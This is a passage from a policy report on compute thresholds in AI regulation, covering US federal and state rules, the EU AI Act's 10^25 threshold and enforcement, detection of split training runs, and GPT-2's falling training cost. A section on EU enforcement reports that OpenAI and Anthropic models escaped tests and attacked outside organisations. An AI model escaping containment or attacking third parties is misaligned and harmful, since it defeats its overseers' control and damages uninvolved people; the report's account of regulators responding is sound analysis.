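The department first turned to cloud companies, which rent out computing power and can see who is using it. In January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule named after an order President Trump had signed in January 2021. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make foreign resellers of their services do the same. The companies would also have had to report any transaction they knew of that could let a foreign person train a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks.

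Executive Order 14110 had temporarily defined that kind of model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. If a foreign customer had spread the run over several smaller clusters, the model would not have met this definition, however many operations the run took in total. The proposal did not cover American customers.

The identity checks had drawn doubts since the department first asked for comments in 2021. Some respondents told the Bureau of Industry and Security that capable criminals would evade them. Others expected substantial costs, or warned that a related power to restrict foreign accounts would drive customers to cloud companies abroad. Respondents also said that providers had no uniform way of checking identity, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. The bureau responded by letting companies adapt their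 checks to their size and risks, and by offering exemptions to those with good measures against abuse.

On 26 January 2024, before there was a reporting rule, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would email the bureau every quarter if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the reporting threshold, or planned to do either within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing the bureau.

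The proposal tightened some definitions. It measured a cluster's speed without sparsity, which ruled out the count of 25,000 H100s. It raised the network requirement to 300 gigabits per second, but dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so an owner could not avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings. It defined training to include fine-tuning. It also covered any American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, as well as anyone located in the United States, so private individuals were exempt only if they stayed below the threshold.

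In practice the threshold exempted nearly everyone. The bureau estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded it, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With fifteen companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. This is little work for information about the largest models in the country, because small developers did not have to report. The proposal left biological models above 10^23 operations to a separate survey.

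Neither proposal had become final when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation left the proposed reporting rule without the order it was meant to carry out. The cloud proposal's reports on training runs and identity checks by foreign resellers also depended on Biden's order, though the duty of cloud companies to identify their own foreign customers rested on Trump's order of 2021. But AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the whole proposal as unfinished in March 2025.

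A later Trump order took a voluntary approach. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes a programme in which companies may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Agencies will develop classified tests to identify models with advanced hacking abilities, and companies will help define which models the programme covers. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the order was meant only for models that are a real step up in these abilities. Testing for ability avoids some weaknesses of a compute threshold, since a test could flag a small model as easily as a large one. But the order expressly rules out any mandatory or licensing scheme, so the government will test only the models that companies choose to submit.

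### California, New York and Illinois

California had tried to go further in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe SB 1047, a state bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, at least $100 million of compute. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and would have let the state's attorney general seek damages from those who did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice.

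A year later he signed SB 53, which focuses on disclosure. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started to. The developer's own later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Frontier developers must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and limits when they release it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

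A frontier developer has further duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

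New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act has the same compute and revenue thresholds and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which must register with the office.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
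|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

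Illinois lawmakers have taken up the same subject in SB 315. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested, noted that Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits. No state official currently checks whether companies have counted their compute correctly. An auditor could do this for a known company but would have no reason to visit one that nobody had heard of.

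The earlier version of the RAISE Act had one provision aimed at cheaper models, covering those distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of compute. At $2 an hour, $5 million rents an H100 for 2.5 million hours, enough for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That is nearly thirty times lower than the main threshold, but still far more than a person with two servers could do in a year.

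SB 53 is more lenient toward people who build on other developers' models. A person counts as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations of their own. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with about 10^26 operations, and someone else fine-tunes it with 10^24, or 1% as many. That person has no duties under the law, even if the fine-tuning undid the model's safety training.

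The revenue test creates a different gap. A new laboratory with rich investors but no products could afford to rent the computing power for a run of 10^26 operations, which costs about $140 million. In California it would have to publish a report and disclose incidents but would not need a safety framework, and the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

The federal government may yet override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding one would require an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

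### Finding a developer who does not report

All of these rules rely on developers to recognize that they are covered and tell the government. If a developer doesn't report a training run, officials have to learn of it some other way.

Authorities have a reasonable chance of discovering an unreported training run of 10^26 operations. A run that large requires many chips and a lot of electricity, and the developer usually has investors, suppliers and many employees. The Commerce Department drew up a list of companies for its January 2024 survey before any company had to report. SB 53 adds protection for employees who report serious dangers and a channel for the public to report safety incidents. Most companies also announce their models because they want customers. If an attorney general saw a powerful new model from an unregistered company, they could ask how much compute went into it.

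Very little of this helps with a run of 10^23 operations on sixteen chips. The developer may work alone, so there might be no colleague to report the run. The developer may also never release the model. Incident reports could reveal the model, but only after it had caused harm and someone had traced the harm back to it. Fines are a weak deterrent for a person who intends to use the model for a serious crime. The state laws don't require a developer this far below the threshold to report anything, so keeping the run secret is not an offence under them.

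### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that the law should target large companies instead of trying to identify dangerous models. A company would take on legal duties once its annual spending on AI research or on compute passed a certain amount. They expect this to cover five to ten American firms. Regulators would then examine everything such a firm does, including how it guards its research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

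Critics' best evidence against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it performs better with more computing power at the time of use, which training compute does not measure. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

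Training compute is also hard to define. Developers may use one model to write training data for another, and a legal definition has to specify whether that work counts. Training runs crash and restart from an earlier point, so the definition also has to specify whether to count the repeated part twice. A model that keeps learning after release might have no final total. Two states could answer these questions differently, so that the same model was covered in one and exempt in the other, and companies near the reporting threshold would have reason to choose whichever method gave the lower figure.

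These are good reasons to regulate a large company as a whole. A company's spending appears in its accounts, which auditors already check, and a covered company's small models would no longer escape regulation because of their size. But the proposal does nothing about a small unknown developer and is not presented as doing so. It is aimed at systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Someone who spends $140,000 on a biological model would be further from a spending threshold designed for OpenAI than from the compute threshold in the 2023 order, which at least set a lower threshold for biology.

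The California report had reached a different conclusion three weeks earlier. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and recommend choosing them to suit a policy's goals. They are wary of relying on a developer's characteristics alone and prefer to combine compute with other measures, such as how many people use a model. They also want governments to be able to replace a measure as well as change its threshold.

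A combination of thresholds that included the number of users could cover a cheap model that became popular, which a 10^26-operation threshold or a revenue test would miss. It would work less well for a model that stayed private, because few people would use it. Users of models with published weights are hard to count, because nobody has a full count of the copies. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a system for reporting harm after release, which would apply whatever the developer's size. This is probably their most useful recommendation for dealing with a small, unknown developer, although it comes too late to prevent the first harm.

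### Detecting a split run in cloud records

A developer who needs far more than sixteen chips, but does not want to report, could rent them in small batches. Banks face a similar problem when customers divide a large deposit into small ones to stay below a reporting limit, a practice called structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) examines how cloud companies could detect structuring in chip rentals.

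A developer could train for a while with one provider, save the partly trained weights and continue with another. It could also split the training among several providers at the same time, with the parts exchanging updates as they ran. Or it could disguise the work as something else, such as a weather simulation.

Seferis and Fist's detection method has two stages. A provider first measures each job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. The provider classes a job as training if it exceeds the limits on all three, and as potentially training if it exceeds any one of them. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a first-stage limit of 10^24, so that the pieces of a divided run are still flagged. The second stage adds together a customer's flagged jobs if they run one after another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot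 of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to finish a frontier run in a reasonable time, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

A developer might divide 10^26 operations into ten jobs of 10^25 and place them with five cloud companies. Each job is below the legal threshold but ten times the first-stage limit, so all ten enter the second stage, where they add up to 10^26. Disguising the jobs does not help much, because a developer can add fake activity to a training job but cannot remove the operations that training needs.

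The argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
- They can record the necessary measurements without reading customers' code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a central authority.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

The assumption about identity looks the weakest. The second stage adds up jobs by customer, so a developer who rents through twenty front companies would appear as twenty customers. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify identities, but comments sent to the Commerce Department in 2021 described much looser practice, and the department never completed its proposal to tighten the checks. Information sharing is also still mostly a plan. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that countries would have to agree to it,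 and a developer could place part of the run in a country that refused.

They also have not tested the method on real jobs. They reason from how training works, and note that the public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training. The only case they identify where the method would fail is a training run whose parts hardly communicate. When they wrote, the experiments they knew of had trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on four separate servers, with about 500 times less communication than usual. They argued that a frontier run would still exchange noticeable amounts of data at regular intervals. Developers have since trained much larger models over ordinary internet connections, so this part of the argument needs checking again.

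Seferis and Fist want to make a secret training run take three years or more, by which time the leading models would be more advanced. They do not claim that they could stop a determined developer. Delay makes sense if the danger lies in having the most advanced model, but it is less reassuring if the danger lies in a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, which would be just as harmful three years later. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two thirds each year. If that continued, a developer who waited three years could reach the ability of a 10^26-operation model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and would have no reason to split the run.

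Applied to small runs, the method would raise a huge number of alarms. Two connected H100 servers might exceed the bandwidth limit, but the second stage would clear them because they could perform only about 7 × 10^23 operations in 18 months at full speed. To catch a run of 10^23 operations, a regulator would have to lower every limit. If the first-stage limit remained a hundredth of the legal threshold, it would be 10^21 operations, which a single H100 running at full speed reaches in about 12 days for around $560. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training. A limit of 10^21 would also flag students, small businesses and anyone else who rented one chip for two weeks. A developer who bought the two servers would still escape detection because they would not appear in the cloud records.

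## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws, and imposes heavier duties above it. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has also set a lower threshold of 10^23, which sixteen H100s can cross in about six months. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2027 to comply.

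### Two classes of general-purpose model

The Act places its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers that publish a model's weights free of charge under an open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

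Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, even if the model is open-source. They must test the model, including by deliberate attack, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from theft. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51, the Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies.

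This definition is relative. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the required level is expected to change as models improve, and do not tie it to any fixed ability. A model could therefore drop out of the class because better ones have appeared, even if it is as dangerous as before.

The 10^23 threshold comes from these guidelines, which are not binding but show how the Commission will enforce the Act. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares them with an earlier draft, which set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its original examples, trained by universities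 and non-profits for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training used 10^24 operations, while an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even below 10^23. Models of weather or physical systems are not general-purpose either. The same is probably true of a DNA model such as Evo 2, since it produces neither language nor pictures. The EU rules therefore have no equivalent of the special threshold for biological models in the 2023 American order.

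The duties depend on a model being placed on the EU market, which is a more serious limit for ordinary hardware. Someone who trains a model at home and never supplies it to others is probably not a provider, however much compute they use. The guidelines do cover some internal uses, such as those that are essential to a service for other people or that affect their rights. A bank that screened loan applicants with its own general-purpose model would be covered. But a law about products would be hard to apply to a model that someone keeps private to commit a crime.

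### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the calculation.

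When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is not dangerous enough for the stricter class, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on safeguards, because a model that needs them still has a risk to manage. The duties of the stricter class apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, those duties end on the day the provider hears the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

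The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The technical ones, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the compute used. Other criteria include benchmark performance, autonomy and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

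The threshold can change without a new law. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The threshold was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, according to *Article 51*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

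### What counts towards the total

For the 10^25 threshold, a provider adds up nearly all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities. This includes pre-training (the long initial run), fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges two models, the compute used to train both counts. Using lower-precision numbers does not reduce the total, because an operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers.

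When counting compute toward the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission leaves out compute spent on safety tests, on failed experiments and on separate models that score the main model's answers during training. It also leaves out the training of the stronger model in distillation. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

Some of these choices give developers room to stay below the threshold. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations for training and 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the company must notify the European Commission. But compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count, so on a literal reading the company could publish the data and report 8 × 10^24. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in the estimate, so a company that reported 8 × 10^24 in good faith could have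 used 1.04 × 10^25.

Heim and Koessler favored counting only pre-training compute. They accept that later improvements can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but argue that scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning adds little to the total. They also consider it impractical to measure a model again each time someone fine-tunes it. This was reasonable in 2024, but leading developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the Act's wider count now looks better.

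### A small firm that modifies an open model

Most small firms will start from someone else's model. Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, which usually means that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A firm that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other.

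Suppose a small French firm adapts the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to insurance documents, using 10 billion tokens of text. The formula from the start of this report gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^10) ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 operations

Sixteen H100s could do this job in three and a half days, for about $2,700 in rental fees. Olmo 3's initial training took about 1.06 × 10^24 operations, and the firm would become a provider if it used about a third of that, or 3.5 × 10^23. The job uses less than 1/180 of that threshold, so the firm has no duties for the model. The table compares this job with three others.

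| What the firm does | Compute it adds | Line for becoming a provider | Duties for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes Olmo 3 on 10 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^23 | None |
| Trains Olmo 3 further on sixteen H100s for two years | 4 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | Those of an ordinary provider, for the new training only |
| Trains a general-purpose model of unknown origin further on sixteen H100s for three months | 5 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | Those of an ordinary provider, for the new training only |
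| Removes the safety training from a model that took 10^25 operations | 1.4 × 10^22 or less | 3.3 × 10^24 | None |

*Own arithmetic, at 40% utilisation. The last row assumes a job a hundred times as large as one that costs $200 at $2 per H100-hour.*

The firm may still have duties for the product it builds around the model. A chatbot must identify itself as an automated system (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). If the firm sells the product for a purpose that the Act treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, further rules apply from 2 December 2027. These duties depend on what the product does, regardless of the amount of compute.

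The last row of the table shows a weakness in the one-third rule. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model's risks in ways the original provider could not foresee. But Lermen and colleagues' $200 experiment on Llama 2 Chat used far less than a third of the model's original training compute. Compute measures the amount of retraining, and even a small amount can greatly change the risk if it targets the safety training. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a firm making such a change had become a provider, but it would first have to learn about the modified model.

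The rule also leaves a gap between the original developer and the modifier. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another firm adds 2.5 × 10^24, the finished model has taken 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The original company is not responsible for the other firm's work, and the other firm added only 31% of the original compute, less than a third. Under the usual test, nobody has to notify the Commission.

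The rules are much harsher on a small firm when it counts as the provider of a model it didn't train. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, and a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the European Commission considers the European firm the provider. That firm could then owe all the duties for a systemic-risk model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. It can also demand documents, order a provider to reduce a risk, or recall a model. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so companies with a turnover below €500 million face at most €15 million. In Help Net Security's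 *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security and outside testing, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي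 يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a violation.

The hardest cases so far concern models that escaped from tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

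In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates those replies to 24 November and notes that the Commission had imposed no penalty. The Act exempts some research before a model reaches the market, but it requires providers of systemic-risk models to manage risks that arise during development. A decision on how these provisions fit together would help show how much of a developer's private work the Commission can examine.

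The Commission is also preparing rules on how long it has to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft with a five-year limit. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. The time limit matters for undeclared models, which officials may discover long after training.

### How an undeclared model would come to notice

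A provider that releases a model leaves evidence. The AI Office could identify the 30 or so companies without training summaries because the models were on the market and the summaries should have been public. If a company publishes a model's parameter count and training data size, anyone can estimate the compute with the short formula. The Commission can then ask for records, designate the model and fine the provider for failing to notify. In that case, the duties date back to when the model crossed the threshold.

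Employees, contractors and others who work with a provider can also report it through an anonymous channel, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build products on a model can complain that its provider has broken the rules. The public has a complaints tool too, but it requires identification and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so an outsider could not use it to report a suspected undeclared training run.

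The AI Office follows developments itself, and in November 2026 it presented a review of new capabilities and incidents to the Act's advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the Act does not require cloud companies to report large training jobs, or owners to register clusters. Officials mostly find models after someone has released them, complained about them or been harmed by them. A private model trained on two servers is therefore as hard to find as it is under the American laws.

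### The dispute over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter largely because a company can estimate compute before training, which gives officials time to ask questions and the company time to prepare tests. Tests of a model's abilities have to wait until the model exists, and nobody knows the number of users until after release. Heim and Koessler add that thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a less capable model. More compute also costs more, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it.

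The Act follows much of this reasoning. Its threshold triggers notification and further assessment, and the provider can contest the result. But the advantage on cost also keeps the threshold from reaching ordinary hardware, because developers who cannot afford 10^25 operations fall below it, whatever their intentions. The argument about evasion assumes that methods stay the same and that the developer starts from scratch. A developer who waits for better algorithms or starts from published weights can use less compute without accepting a weaker model.

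Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for any fixed threshold to work. Better data, better training methods and more computation when the model is run can all make a small model stronger. Researchers have also been poor at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale, so governments cannot know where to set the threshold. Hooker found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in the policies that use them.

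Hooker gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters but easily outperforms Falcon, an earlier model with 180 billion. Falcon's developers reported about 3.5 trillion training tokens and Meta about 15 trillion, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3. Llama 3 therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. A fivefold reduction in compute in under a year is large and still supports Hooker, but part of the apparent efficiency came from training the smaller model on more data.

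Hooker also warned that vague definitions would let developers manipulate their totals. The Commission's guidelines, published a year later, address much of this criticism by specifying what counts toward the total, although the 30% margin and the treatment of public data leave some room for manipulation. The criticism of fixed numbers is harder to answer. The Commission can change the threshold but had not done so two years after the Act took effect. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations in August 2024 would have taken about 1.1 × 10^24 in August 2026, which is close to the compute used in Olmo 3's initial training run.

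This does not mean the Commission should lower the threshold, because Heim and Koessler point out that there are reasons to move a threshold either way. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but raising it would spare smaller developers if models of that size turned out to be fairly safe. The Act's relative definition is also a reason to raise it, since the most advanced models keep using more compute. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability would instead want to lower it.

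Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a certain percentage of new models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. This would keep the list of regulated models up to date, but a developer planning a training run in January would not know where that year's threshold would fall, and performance cannot be measured until a model is finished. Heim and Koessler therefore have the better argument about early warning from large developers, and Hooker about what a fixed number misses.

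Designation is the Act's remedy for models that the threshold misses. It can work for a famous model, because officials can test the model and see how many people use it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about a third of 10^25 operations, is one example. A model that stays on its owner's two servers has no registered users and no published benchmark results, so the Scientific Panel would have no evidence for an alert.

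## Retraining GPT-2 and the falling compute cost of a fixed ability

GPT-2 is an unusually well-documented example of how the compute needed for a fixed ability falls over time. OpenAI trained the language model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and held back the full version for months because it feared misuse. Training an equally good model cost about $43,000 then and costs less than $100 now. Cheaper chips and better methods both contributed to this drop, but only better methods help a developer stay below a compute threshold, because compute thresholds are measured in operations.

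### The price of GPT-2 since 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week. At a rental price of $8 an hour each, that comes to about $43,000 (32 processors × 168 hours × $8). These figures come from OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). The total is what a paying customer would have spent, and OpenAI's actual bill may have been different.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's training compute. Karpathy puts the training data at 100 billion tokens, so the short formula gives 6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^11) ≈ 9 × 10^20 FLOP. Hans Gundlach, who studies algorithmic progress at MIT, uses the same token count in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, but thinks it could be three times too high or too low.

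Karpathy has since retrained GPT-2 several times. In May 2024 he reproduced its smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in 90 minutes on eight A100 chips for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Later that year he reproduced the full-sized model in 24 hours on one server with eight H100s, which cost $28 an hour, or $672 in all (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). Both runs used llm.c, a compact training program that Karpathy wrote.

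In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train a small chatbot from start to finish. At launch, four hours on an eight-H100 server produced a model that could hold a simple conversation, for about $100. Twelve hours produced one slightly better than GPT-2, for about $290 at the $24 an hour that Willison (2025) gives in *nanochat*. By the end of January 2026 the time needed to beat GPT-2 had fallen to 3.04 hours, or $73. In March it was 2.02 hours, or about $48, according to the project's guide (Karpathy, *nanochat*, 2025), and contributors have since beaten that time.

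| | OpenAI, 2019 | llm.c, 2024 | nanochat, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 32 TPU v3 processors | 8 H100s | 8 H100s |
| Time | 168 hours | 24 hours | 3.04 hours |
| Rental cost | $43,000 | $672 | $73 |
| Training compute | 9 × 10^20 FLOP | 3 × 10^20 FLOP | 4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Test of equality with GPT-2 | | HellaSwag | CORE |

*The first two compute figures are own arithmetic from the token counts in Gundlach's essay. The third is a round figure from Karpathy's guide, and would mean that the H100s ran at about 46% of their top speed.*

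A single RTX 5090 could perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP in under six days at 40% utilisation. The original 9 × 10^20 FLOP would take the same card about four months. The card has less memory than the nanochat settings require, but Karpathy's guide explains how to process the data in smaller batches so that the training run fits.

The comparison depends on the test. HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most sensible ending for a short passage. Karpathy trained the 2024 model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, and Gundlach warns that this text may be closer to what HellaSwag tests. CORE is harder to match by luck because it combines 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565 on it, the January model 0.2585 and the March model 0.2571. These scores support the claim that the cost of matching GPT-2's average performance on these tests fell from $43,000 to under $100, though the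 new models may still be worse than GPT-2 at some tasks. The ability is also very modest, and Karpathy compares talking to the nanochat model to talking to a kindergartener.

### Separating chips from methods

Gundlach divides the fall in cost between 2019 and 2024 into three parts. Computing power became about ten times cheaper. Karpathy used about a third as many operations, partly because he trained on better data and repeated it less often. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 mostly to software that uses more of the chips' capacity.

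The first of these factors looks too high. Gundlach uses the H100's advertised speed, which assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, computing power became only about five times cheaper, and the unexplained factor rises to about four. The hardware figures also support a factor of about four, since OpenAI's run would have used about 11% of what its processors could do in a week, while Karpathy's used about 44% of what eight H100s could do in a day.

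| Source of the saving | 2019 to 2024 | 2019 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing power | 5.4 times | 6.3 times |
| Fuller use of the chips | 4 times | 4.2 times |
| Fewer operations | 3 times | 22 times |
| Total | 64 times | 590 times |

*Own arithmetic from the figures above. The factors multiply, and the totals differ slightly from the products because of rounding.*

Karpathy puts the reduction in cost at 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Only the 22-fold reduction in operations affects a compute threshold, and it works out to about 1.6-fold a year. If the 2019 token count is wrong by a factor of three, that yearly figure could be between 1.3 and 1.8. The other savings let more people afford a run of a given size, but they don't change the number of operations it takes.

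Data accounts for part of the reduction in operations. The March 2026 record came from switching to ClimbMix, a dataset published by Nvidia, which cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Gundlach estimates that better data made training two to four times more efficient over the period, for a fixed amount of data. A larger reduction may have come from how developers used data. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, and could have trained it much more efficiently by collecting more text and using it once.

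### The nanoGPT speed-run

The nanoGPT speed-run, a public contest, gives a more detailed record of how methods improved. Contributors compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible, with every run using the same data and eight H100s. A run counts once the model reaches a loss of 3.28 on text it has not seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens.

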